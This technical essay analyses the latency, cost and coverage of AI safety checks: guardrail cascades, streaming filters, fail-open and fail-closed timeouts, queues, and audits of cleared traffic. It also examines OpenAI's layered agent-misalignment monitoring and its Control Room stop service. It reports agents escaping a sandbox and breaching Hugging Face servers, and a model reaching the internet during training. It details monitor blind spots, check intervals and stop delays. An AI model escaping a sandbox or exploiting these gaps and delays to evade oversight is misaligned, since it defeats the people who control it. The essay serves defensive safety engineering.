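HaloGuard 2.0's developers report that it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, but this figure divides the 23.7 milliseconds for one step among 64 responses. Each response still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. At 60 tokens a second, a new token arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, so a step takes 1.4 times as long as the gap between tokens. If the monitor read one token per step, it would be about 180 tokens behind after ten seconds. Reading two tokens per step would probably let it keep up, because most of the step's time is overhead.

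### What Cloudflare and Amazon do by default

Cloudflare's handling of responses depends on the interface. The gateway endpoints hold back the response for checking, while the REST API streams it and only logs the verdict, even if the customer has set the category to block. A developer who switches from the gateway to the REST API to restore streaming would therefore lose the ability to block harmful responses. Both interfaces enforce checks on the prompt. Cloudflare says it plans to support streaming fully.

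By default, Amazon Bedrock buffers one or more chunks of a response and applies the customer's policies before sending them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the user while checking it. AWS says the default is more accurate but adds some delay.

AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default window for agents at 50 characters, and customers can choose a longer one to reduce the number of calls. At about four characters per token, the model in the example writes 50 characters in 0.2 seconds. The 992-token response would need about 80 checks, which could wrongly stop up to 8% of harmless responses if each check had a false positive rate of 0.1%. A 1,000-character window would reduce this to four checks, but the model would take more than four seconds to fill the first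 window.

### When the output is an action

Cutting off a text response limits the damage because harm usually grows with the amount shown. But an AI agent can also send emails, transfer money or delete files. A harmful payment does all its damage at once, so the check has to finish before the payment goes out.

Blocking delays an action less than it delays text, because the service has to wait for the complete command before carrying it out anyway. A 300-millisecond check therefore adds only 300 milliseconds.

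*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a blocking check can enforce if its information is always correct. The check receives each proposed action and a record of the actions already carried out, then allows, blocks or replaces the new one. It can enforce a daily limit on transfers to one person by keeping a running total. With a limit of €1,000, a check that read each transfer separately would approve ten payments of €900 to the same person in one day.

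A blocking check can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can retract the payment by then. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have followed the rule. A system that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, much as a service can hold back text until a check clears it.

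Real checks also make mistakes, and blocking changes what an agent does next. Ray shows that a check's error rates, measured on agents running without it, may not predict how well it works in use. For example, an agent may respond to a block by trying the same action in another form. If a check has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful attempt, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. An operator can reduce this risk by pausing the agent after a block and asking a person to look.

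If the service can undo a step, the agent can take it before a slower check of that step finishes, as long as every pending check finishes before the next irreversible action. For example, the agent might edit files while the service keeps the old versions, or draft an email without sending it.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and only the last is irreversible. Waiting two seconds for check L after every step would add 40 seconds. If the service waited only before the last step, it would add about two seconds, provided the earlier verdicts had arrived by then. When L flags an earlier step, the service has to undo that step and any later ones that depended on it.

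The operator has to decide which actions are reversible. Opening a web page can be irreversible, because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists. When it is unclear whether the service can undo an action, it is safer to make the check on that action blocking.

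## Trading coverage against response time under a delay limit

In the running example, checking each response with P and then L adds 82 milliseconds on average, but the 95.9% of responses that P clears appear with no added delay, and the other 4.09% wait two seconds for L. The added delay is therefore zero at p95, because fewer than 5% of responses go to L, and two seconds at p99, because more than 1% do.

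When S runs between P and L, the share of outputs that wait for L falls to 0.89%. The p99 delay falls to 50 milliseconds, S's running time, and coverage falls from 90.25% to 88.4%.

A schedule can also meet a delay limit on average while some responses far exceed it. S followed by L adds an average of 452 milliseconds, within a 500-millisecond limit, but a fifth of all responses wait 2,050 milliseconds.

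Percentiles also leave out some delays. If escalations are independent, a user who receives 20 responses has a 57% chance of at least one two-second wait when L runs directly after P, and a 16% chance when S runs between them. A chemistry teacher would probably wait more often, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same subjects.

### Comparing the schedules

The table combines the delays with the costs and coverage calculated for the cascades, assuming that the checks make independent mistakes and that each one starts immediately and always takes the same time.

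| Schedule | Coverage | Harmless responses blocked | Compute per response | p95 delay | p99 delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 95% | 39,960 | 0.01 | 0 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| P, then S (low threshold) | 93.1% | 7,992 | 0.05 | 0 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| P, then S (strict threshold) | 66.5% | 200 | 0.05 | 0 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| S alone (strict threshold) | 70% | 4,995 | 1 | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
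| P, then S, then L | 88.4% | 8 | 0.32 | 0 ms | 50 ms | 2,050 ms |
| P, then S (both thresholds), then L | 91.8% | 208 | 0.29 | 0 ms | 50 ms | 2,050 ms |
| P, then L | 90.25% | 40 | 1.24 | 0 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| S, then L | 93.1% | 200 | 7.02 | 2,050 ms | 2,050 ms | 2,050 ms |
| L alone | 95% | 999 | 30 | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |

Readers can use the table by first crossing out the schedules that break the delay limit, then any schedule that another one matches or beats in every remaining column. The schedules left form the frontier, where improving one column always makes another worse.

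A limit of 500 milliseconds at p99 rules out the last three schedules. S alone is also a poor choice, because running P, then S with both thresholds, then L gives higher coverage, fewer false blocks and lower compute at the same p99 delay.

If the 500-millisecond limit applies to every response, L can't block anything, and only the first four schedules remain. P followed by S at its strict threshold catches 66.5% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks about 200 harmless ones. Using S's low threshold instead catches 266 more harmful responses but blocks about 7,800 more harmless ones, or 29 for each additional catch. The strict threshold is therefore better only if releasing a harmful response is less than about 29 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

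An operator who wants no more than about 200 false blocks gets 66.5% coverage if every response must meet the delay limit. If only 99% of responses must meet it, adding L raises coverage to 88.4% and reduces false blocks to 8, but uses another 0.27 units of compute per response.

An operator can also calculate how much the stricter promise adds to its losses. With the earlier losses of 100,000 units for a miss and 1,000 for a false block, the schedule with both of S's thresholds has the lowest total loss in the table, 8.7 million units per million responses. This schedule meets the p99 limit, so that limit adds nothing to the operator's loss. The best schedule under the hard limit is P followed by S at the low threshold, with a loss of 14.9 million units per million responses. Promising the limit on every response instead of 99% of them therefore adds about 6 units of loss per response.

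### Keeping within a percentile limit

If the p99 limit is shorter than L's running time, at most 1% of responses can go to L. P followed by S and L sends 0.89% of responses to L, which leaves little room. If P's false positive rate rose from 4% to 4.6%, slightly more than 1% of responses would go to L, and the p99 delay would jump from 50 to 2,050 milliseconds.

Tuning a threshold on past traffic doesn't guarantee that escalations will stay within the quota. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested this on driving data, where a program chooses which frames to process more thoroughly. A threshold alone stayed within the delay budget in 174 of 336 settings, while adding a running cap on escalations kept the program within budget in all 336. With a 1% quota, the cap would allow at most 6 escalations in the first 500 responses and 11 in the first 1,000.

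A safety system with such a cap also needs a rule for responses that arrive when the quota is full. Following S's verdict is safer than releasing them all, which would let attackers fill the quota with suspicious but harmless requests and then send a harmful one.

A limit on the mean delay gives even less protection. *COGNIT-Guard* chooses its escalation threshold to minimise errors, with an extra penalty for false positives, while keeping the mean delay under a limit. In a live test on 130 prompts, it escalated 7, with a mean delay of 42 milliseconds and a p95 of 76 milliseconds. The mean is within the 50 milliseconds that the paper gives as a typical production limit, but the p95 exceeds it.

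The same test shows that a cascade can be slower than its second stage alone. COGNIT-Guard's larger model took an average of 22 milliseconds, while the screen, which runs on an ordinary processor, took 39. The cascade therefore saves accelerator time but makes users wait longer. An operator with a strict delay limit and a spare accelerator would do better to run the larger model on every prompt.

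### Choosing checks under a hard limit

When checks for different hazards run one after another, their times add up, and a hard limit may not allow enough time for all of them. Choosing which to run is then a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pick the items with the highest total value without exceeding a limit on total weight. Here the items are checks, each check's weight is its running time, and its value is the harm it prevents.

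Suppose the limit is 500 milliseconds and a service has three invented checks, which never catch the same output.

| Check | Time | Harmful outputs caught per million | Caught per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 300 ms | 60 | 0.20 |
| Fraud | 250 ms | 45 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 250 ms | 45 | 0.18 |

The ordering rule, which picks the check with the highest ratio first, selects the weapons check and leaves 200 milliseconds, too little for either of the other checks. The weapons check catches 60 harmful outputs, whereas the fraud and privacy checks together take the full 500 milliseconds and catch 90. The weapons check alone is the better choice if a weapons output does more than 1.5 times as much harm as either of the other kinds.

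The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and *GRaSP* (2026), a paper on retrieving documents from servers in several regions, shows that the difficulty comes from the budget. If the only limits are on how many documents the program takes, it can find the exact answer by sorting them by net value and taking the best ones. A budget on their total cost makes the problem NP-hard, because each choice affects which other documents still fit within the budget.

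As with ordering, an operator with a short list of checks can try every combination, since ten checks have only 1,024 combinations. This also accounts for overlap between checks, because the operator can measure what each combination catches instead of adding up the checks' separate values.

With many more items, a program can work through them one at a time and record the best choice of items and its total value for every time limit up to 500 milliseconds. For each new item, it compares the best total without the item to the item's value plus the best total for the time left over at each limit. The finished record is a frontier of value against delay. *KnapSpec* (2026) similarly treats the layers of a language model as knapsack items, with running time as the weight, and solves the problem for a range of time budgets.

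If each check has its own hardware, all three can run in parallel and finish in 300 milliseconds. The delay limit then excludes only checks that take more than 500 milliseconds by themselves, and the compute budget limits which of the others can run.

### When running times vary

Checks vary in how long they take, so an operator has to decide how often a set of checks may exceed the limit. Suppose two checks each take 100 milliseconds on 98% of responses and 400 milliseconds on the other 2%. Each has a p99 delay of 400 milliseconds, and adding these gives 800, which suggests that running one after the other would break a 500-millisecond limit at p99.

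If the slow runs are independent, however, both checks are slow on only 0.04% of responses. The total is 500 milliseconds or less on the other 99.96%, so the pair meets the limit. If the checks share a server and slow down together, the total is 800 milliseconds on 2% of responses and the pair exceeds the limit. The operator therefore needs to measure the total delay of the set, since the checks' individual delays don't determine it.

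The best choice can also change while checking is under way, because a slow first check leaves less time for the second.

Some delays have nothing to do with the response being checked, for example when a server is briefly busy with another task. An operator can reduce these with hedged requests, which means sending the same check to a second server if the first is late and using whichever verdict arrives first. Suppose a check takes 50 milliseconds on 99% of responses and one second on the rest. Sending a duplicate after 60 milliseconds adds only 1% more requests. Nearly all the slow checks then finish in 110 milliseconds, and only about one in 10,000 responses still takes a second. Hedging doesn't help when a long text causes the delay or every server is overloaded.

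### Starting slow checks early

In a speculative start, a service begins an expensive check before it knows whether the check is necessary, then cancels it if a cheaper check clears the output. Escalated outputs wait only for the slower of the two checks.

In the running example, the service could start S and L together whenever P flags a response. L's verdict would then arrive after 2,000 milliseconds instead of 2,050. S clears about 32,000 of the flagged responses, and L runs for 50 milliseconds on each of these before the service cancels it. If L uses compute at a steady rate, each cancelled run wastes 0.75 units, which raises the average compute per response from 0.32 to 0.34 units.

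That saves little time because S is fast. If S took a second, starting L speculatively would save a second on each response that S flags. But L would be half finished whenever the service cancelled it, and average compute would rise from 0.32 to 0.80 units. An operator should also confirm that cancelling a run frees the hardware.

When a service holds back the whole response, starting L early can keep it from adding any delay. P scores the text as the model writes it, so L can start at the first flag. If P flags the text 10 seconds into a 16.5-second response, L finishes at 12 seconds, 4.5 seconds before the model finishes writing. L has then checked only the text written in the first 10 seconds, so another check has to cover the rest.

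Services can also check a prompt while the guarded model starts work, an approach described in *Async Guardrails*, Vstorm's documentation for an open-source library. If the check takes 300 milliseconds and the model needs 400 to produce its first word, running them at the same time cuts the wait for that word from 700 milliseconds to 400.

Running the prompt check concurrently with generation wastes the generated output when the check rejects the prompt. Cloudflare's gateway finishes the check first, so a blocked prompt uses no tokens on the guarded model, as Liao notes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. Concurrent checking is also riskier for agents, which may act before the check finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky, and a parallel check when speed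 matters more than wasted work.

### Delays measured in 2025 and 2026

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports measured safety-check delays of 38 milliseconds for the fastest classifier it names and up to 8.6 seconds for general-purpose models that reasoned before giving a verdict.

*Persona Guardrail* reports that a call to the model in Uber's production guardrail took a median of 19 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 77 milliseconds, at 5 requests per second. The model writes a single token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all of its time processing the input. About 93% of that input is a fixed set of instructions, and the server reuses the stored results for it. The paper's comparison of candidate models lists a median of 95 milliseconds for the same model. A new serving design reduced delay by about 30%, which isn't enough to explain the gap, so the two tests probably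 used different conditions.

Adding up the delays of a guardrail's parts can underestimate how long its slowest responses take. In one version of *Reflex-Guard*, the parts take about 38 milliseconds in total, but the 99th-percentile delay is 326 milliseconds.

A system can also break a hard limit even if its p95 is below it. The roadside system in *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* has a safety limit of 150 milliseconds. Its rule filter, classifier, language model and judges together have a p95 of 118 milliseconds, but up to 5% of its decisions could still take longer than the limit.

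Monitors that read every token add a small delay to each one. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports a delay of about 2.3 milliseconds per token, which increased the time to generate a 1,024-token response from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. A person reading the response as it is generated would hardly notice, but an agent that needs the complete response would wait another 2.4 seconds.

Changing how a reviewer works can save more time than rescheduling it. *Protect* (2025) outputs its verdict before its explanation, so a service can act on the label after a median of 65 milliseconds for text. This only works if the reviewer can reach a good verdict without writing out its reasoning first.

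Two groups had the reviewer reason in the model's internal activations instead of writing its reasoning out as text. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports a 12.9-fold speedup with about the same F1 as a reviewer that writes out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues report speedups of 12.6 to 15.7 times for REALGUARD. Its largest version took 57 milliseconds and had a higher F1 on prompts than the 792-millisecond reviewer.

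If L became 12.9 times faster without losing accuracy, it would take about 155 milliseconds. Together, P, S with both thresholds, and L would then add at most 205 milliseconds, and the operator could meet the hard limit with 91.8% coverage and about 208 false blocks. Under the original hard limit, coverage was only 66.5% with a similar number of false blocks. Both groups tested their own models on benchmarks, so the operator would have to confirm the accuracy on live traffic.

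### Queues

The delays in the comparison table assume that L is always free. If it is busy, new escalations have to queue. In the simplest model, one copy of L takes *s* seconds per response on average and is busy for a share *u* of the time, called its utilisation. The mean time from escalation to verdict is

*T* = *s*/(1 − *u*)

To see why, suppose a new response finds *n* others ahead of it on average. It waits for those reviews and then for its own, so *T* = *s* + *ns*. If *a* responses arrive per second and each stays for *T* seconds, then *n* = *aT*. The utilisation is *u* = *a* × *s*, so *T* = *s* + *uT*, which gives the formula. The formula assumes that responses arrive at random and that review times vary so much that a review in progress has, on average, as long left as a new one.

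| Utilisation | One copy of L | Two copies sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 s | 2.7 s |
| 80% | 10 s | 5.6 s |
| 90% | 20 s | 10.5 s |

If every review took exactly two seconds, the mean for one copy would be 3 seconds at 50% utilisation and 11 at 90%.

At 50% utilisation, one copy of L receives an escalation every four seconds on average. If escalations rise by 80%, utilisation reaches 90% and the mean response time rises from 4 seconds to 20. With P as the screen, an 80% rise would occur if attacks grew from 0.1% to about 3.7% of traffic, even if total traffic stayed the same. If escalations more than doubled, the queue would keep growing until the burst ended.

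Uber measured a much smaller rise in delay than the formula predicts. When the load on one accelerator increased from 5 to 50 requests per second, the median delay rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds and the p99 from 77 to 104. Utilisation stayed below 65%, the level at which the formula predicts nearly three times the unloaded delay. Accelerators can process many requests together, which probably explains the smaller rise. The test didn't include higher utilisation, where the formula predicts the sharpest increases.

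An operator can protect against bursts by keeping spare copies of L, or by estimating each response's wait before adding it to the queue. If the wait would exceed the limit, the service can apply its timeout rule at once. It should also cancel reviews that are already too late, because they delay the ones behind them. Uber's guardrail rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the accelerator so that they don't slow down the rest. If those users get no answer, the length limit blocks more requests than the guardrail's classification errors do, since Uber puts its false-block rate below 1%.

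### When a check doesn't finish in time

If the delay limit passes before a check returns a verdict, the service can release the output (failing open) or block it (failing closed). It can also fall back on another check, a safer reply or a less capable model.

When its safety check does not complete, Cloudflare blocks the request if the customer has set any hazard category to block, and otherwise lets it through. The check typically adds 500 milliseconds. If that is close to the median, a customer who set a 500-millisecond limit would have to apply a timeout rule to about half of all requests. Long texts take more time because Cloudflare splits them into chunks and checks each one separately.

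Other companies have chosen different defaults. According to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, requests fail closed by default if Google's screening service, Model Armor, can't process them, though customers can choose to fail open. But Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that Vertex, another Google product, can skip Model Armor and continue when the service is unavailable. OpenAI advises developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out.

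An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from the time of the o1-preview model, describes a system that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The service still returns its usual success code, and only an error message inside the result shows that the text wasn't checked. A developer who doesn't look for that message would treat the output as checked.

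To compare the rules in the running example, suppose the service runs P and then L, and L times out on a random 5% of escalated responses. The timeouts affect about 48 harmful responses and 1,998 harmless ones.

| Rule when L times out | Coverage | Harmless responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 85.7% | 38 |
| Block | 90.5% | 2,036 |
| Follow S (low threshold) | 90.4% | 438 |

When L times out, following S's verdict gives almost the same coverage as blocking everything, with about a fifth as many false blocks. The service can start S together with L so that the verdict is ready, which adds only 0.04 units of compute per response.

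Without a result from S, whether to block or release a response should depend on what earlier checks have found. Among responses that P flags, 42 are harmless for every harmful one, so blocking makes sense if releasing a harmful response is more than 42 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. This threshold is about 9 if both P and S have flagged the response, and 999 if no check has finished. A service could therefore reasonably release responses when its first check breaks down and block them when its last one does.

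Failing closed is easier to justify if the user gets a weaker answer instead of a block. Anthropic already answers with a less capable model when its classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, and an operator could do the same after a timeout. If a false block causes a loss of 1,000 units, blocking after a flag from P is worthwhile when a harmful release causes a loss of more than 42,000. If the fallback is a weaker answer that is safe, and giving it unnecessarily causes a loss of 100 units, that threshold falls to 4,200.

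These calculations assume that timeouts happen at random, but an attacker may be able to cause them with very long inputs or a flood of suspicious requests. If every attack made L time out, failing open would reduce coverage to zero. Failing closed would stop those attacks, but a flood could then block many legitimate users whose responses P flags.

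## Checks that finish after delivery, and audits of what was cleared

A check that is too slow to finish before the service delivers a response can still run afterward. Such an asynchronous check adds no delay, so the operator can use slower and more thorough reviewers than a delay limit would allow. But some or all of the harm may be done before the check finishes.

### When a late verdict still helps

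A late check can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

The time to detect runs from the start of the harmful behaviour to the alarm, including any wait before the check begins. The time to decide is how long a person or program needs to judge whether the alarm is real. The time to stop is how long it takes to cut off the model or close the user's account.

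A bank transfer leaves no time for these steps, so its check has to block the transfer until the check finishes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. But suppose a user collects instructions for a weapon from 40 answers spread evenly over two hours. If the three steps take 30 minutes in total, the service can still withhold about the last 30 answers.

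Many late catches prevent only part of the harm. Let *d* be the share that a late catch still prevents. The earlier rule for deciding whether a check is worth running then becomes

*q* × *r* × *d* × *H* > *c*

In the running example, a hard limit of 500 milliseconds stopped L from blocking anything. P followed by S at its strict threshold blocked 665 harmful responses and about 200 harmless ones. Another 8,058 responses scored between S's two thresholds, and 266 of those were harmful. If the service releases them and runs L on them afterwards, L flags 253 of the harmful ones and about 8 harmless ones. Running L this way uses 0.24 units per response, averaged over all traffic. The three checks then find 918 harmful responses, or 91.8% of the total, the same share as when L could block, but users have already seen 253 of them.

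About 3.3% of the responses that L checks here are harmful, so L is worth running if *d* × *H* is more than about 960 units. If a miss does 100,000 units of harm, a late catch has to prevent only about 1% of that harm for L to be worth running.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses asynchronous checks on its own AI agents, some of which work for hours without supervision. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the version announced in March 2026, in which a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended and sent suspicious ones to people. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the model reviewed tens of millions of interactions. Because review began only after a session ended, a problem in the first hour of a ten-hour session would have gone unreviewed for at least nine hours.

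By July, OpenAI had built a faster monitor for a model designed to work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the monitor follows the whole series of actions because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. Pausing prevents further harm while the user decides, but every false alarm leaves an agent idle until someone responds. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

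OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current system's four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Misalignment here means behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users or acting without permission.

1. **Layer 0, activation probes.** These run at every token the model produces, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms.
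2. **Layer 1, a reviewer model.** It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports.
3. **Layer 2, an investigating agent.** It can read the agent's full history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for incidents that require someone to step in, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
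4. **Layer 3, automated investigation.** On sensitive workloads, it compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The layers are ordered as in a cascade, but the later ones also use new evidence. Layers 0 and 1 depend on the model's activations and what it wrote. A network log comes from a separate system and can record a connection that is missing from the transcript, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the reviewer's.

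Some traffic skips the first layer, the probes, and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI does this for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and for reinforcement learning runs on the most capable models. This uses more compute, but the reviewer also sees the cases the probes would have missed. For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving to checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

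In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covered, with large differences between workloads. Anthropic's production classifiers use about 1% as much compute as the model they guard. A reviewer that reads everything can easily account for the gap, since one that used a fifth as much compute as the agent would reach 20% without any other layer running.

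OpenAI's monitoring system now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most powerful models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. An incident in July had shown that coverage matters as much as accuracy.

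### The July replay and the September alert

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They later broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations where the incident began. As with Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats, the accuracy of the checks made no difference because they were not running.

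OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the responders had taken 30 minutes to decide, they would still have had more than 29 hours to act. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff could have interrupted the agents well before they reached any external service.

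The replay is good evidence that the slow layers can be fast enough for an attack that takes more than a day, but much weaker evidence of how many incidents the system would catch. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after studying this incident, so testing them on it is like choosing a threshold on the test data. One success in one trial is also consistent with a detection rate as low as 5%. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent validation.

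An earlier replay in July used a small set of cases in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Some of the difference could be chance, because the model doesn't repeat its actions exactly.

A real case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. So the team could investigate while the run was still going.

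The monitors didn't stop the model from getting out and contacting an outside chatbot, but they limited what could happen next. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

The September case is more convincing than the replay because the monitors had to detect something new. But we know about it only because they succeeded. If they missed a similar escape that month and nobody noticed it by other means, it would not appear in any report.

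### Control Room

An alert is useful only if someone can stop the model. OpenAI's research jobs run on code that many teams write and change, so a stop button inside each job would be unreliable. In November, the company announced Control Room, a central service that gives or refuses permission to use a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets an ID from Control Room. A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it is safe to run.
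2. Each time the job asks a model for output, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output.

The stop takes at most 35 seconds. The engines store permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, so an engine can continue briefly on an old one. At 60 tokens a second, a model could write 2,100 more tokens in 35 seconds, enough for an agent to issue several commands. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

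CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. The table lists this delay with the others that OpenAI has reported.

| Step | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| From surfacing of suspicious activity to alert | 30 min | Target, August |
| From escape to alert, Hugging Face incident | About 30 min | Replay |
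| From escape to flag, September case | Within 15 min | Real case |
| From flag to human review, September case | 3 min | Real case |
| From a top-priority alert to a pause, if staff can't rule out a real problem | 30 min | Rule for staff, August |
| From stop order to last output | Up to 35 s | Stated maximum, November |

All these figures come from OpenAI. With checks 30 minutes apart, harmful activity could continue for 30 minutes before the next check, another 30 before the alert and 30 more before a decision. Control Room's delay would be less than 1% of the total of about an hour and a half, so eliminating it would hardly shorten that total. Faster detection or an earlier pause would help far more.

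The delay matters more when a monitor triggers the stop without waiting for a person, as Control Room allows. Speed then depends on how many false stops researchers will tolerate. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

Stopping the model also doesn't stop everything it started in the research job. A program that an agent has already launched might keep running without further output from the model, so responders may need to shut down that program or cut its network connection as well.

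If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and was due to reach other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

Failing closed is easier to accept here than in a public chat service because a breakdown delays research instead of cutting off customers. OpenAI's public services have separate systems for taking down a model.

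### What other developers publish

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed error rates and compute use for their probes, and Anthropic has also published the results of paid attacks. Those figures are self-reported too, but they concern a different problem. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that both companies' probes target misuse by people and that neither paper deals with a misaligned model. Most of OpenAI's figures measure speed of response, so the published numbers can't show which company's monitoring catches more.

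*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* contrasts OpenAI's activation classifiers with Anthropic's separate safety classifiers. The two designs are more similar than this contrast suggests, because Anthropic's production system also starts with a probe on the model's activations. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a check that finishes after delivery is Claude's self-assessment, but the published rates for it don't show how much harm it misses.

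OpenAI also discloses individual cases. In September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary procedure, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A rise in such reports could mean that models are behaving worse or that monitors are finding more. To tell which, the company needs to estimate how much its monitors miss.

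### Auditing what a screen cleared

Later checks in a cascade don't cover the responses that the first check clears, so an audit runs a better check on a random sample of them. OpenAI sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

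A 5% sample can reveal recurring failures but offers little protection against a single incident. If the probes miss a harmful action, the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing it. If the same failure happens 45 times and the sampling is independent, the reviewer has a 90% chance of seeing at least one instance.

In the running example, P clears 959,090 responses, and 50 of them are harmful. Auditing 5% of these with L means reading about 47,950 responses. The sample contains 2.5 harmful responses on average, of which L flags about 2.4. L also raises about 48 false alarms. There is a 9% chance that the audit finds no harmful responses at all:

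(1 − 0.05 × 0.95)⁵⁰ = 0.088

The audit uses 1.44 million units of compute, more than the 1.24 million that the entire P-then-L cascade uses.

Someone has to confirm each flag before the operator estimates how many harmful responses P missed. Counting all 50 or so flags as real and multiplying by 20 would give an estimate of about 1,000 missed responses instead of 50. Subtracting the expected 48 false alarms wouldn't make the estimate reliable, because the number of false alarms varies by about 7 either way between samples, and only 2.4 real finds are expected.

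With confirmed finds, the estimate is

missed responses = confirmed finds / (share audited × share that L catches)

If the audit finds two misses, the estimated total is 2/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 42. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 150, so P's coverage could be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%. If the audit finds none, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that P missed no more than about 63.

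The formula also assumes that L catches 95% of what P misses. If L misses the same outputs as P, even an audit of every cleared response would find nothing. Running known attacks through both checks can reveal some of these shared failures, but not those that only new attacks would expose. Using a different model or a human reader for part of the audit gives further protection.

### Making audits cheaper

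The audit can be a cascade too. If S checks the sample first and L checks only what S flags, the audit takes about 336,000 units instead of 1.44 million. It finds 2.33 harmful responses on average instead of 2.38, and false alarms fall from 48 to about 10. For the original 1.44 million units, the operator could audit 21% of cleared traffic and find about 10 harmful responses. However, the cascade can't find harmful responses that both P and S miss. Sending a small random share directly to L would allow the audit to detect some of them.

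An audit needs a large sample to measure how often a good screen misses, but a small one is enough to notice that the screen has stopped working. Suppose a new kind of attack reduces P's coverage from 95% to 20%, as in the earlier example. P then clears 800 harmful responses per million instead of 50. Auditing 0.5% of the cleared responses with L finds 3.8 of those 800 on average, compared with 0.24 of the 50 when P works normally.

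If the operator treats two or more confirmed finds as a warning, this small audit detects the failure about 89% of the time and gives a false warning about 2.4% of the time. It uses 144,000 units, or 12% of the cascade's compute. The failure lets through about 710 more harmful responses per million. If each does 100,000 units of harm, the loss is 71 million units, so the audit can be worth running even if such failures are rare.

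A random audit is an inefficient way to find harmful responses. Each find takes about 606,000 units, the same per find as running L on everything that P clears. The audit is useful mainly because it prompts the operator to fix the screen.

### Sampling near the threshold

A cleared response that P scored just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one with a very low score, so the operator can sample high-scoring cleared responses more heavily in an audit. For example, the 50,000 highest-scoring cleared responses might contain 30 of the 50 harmful ones, and the other 909,090 might contain 20.

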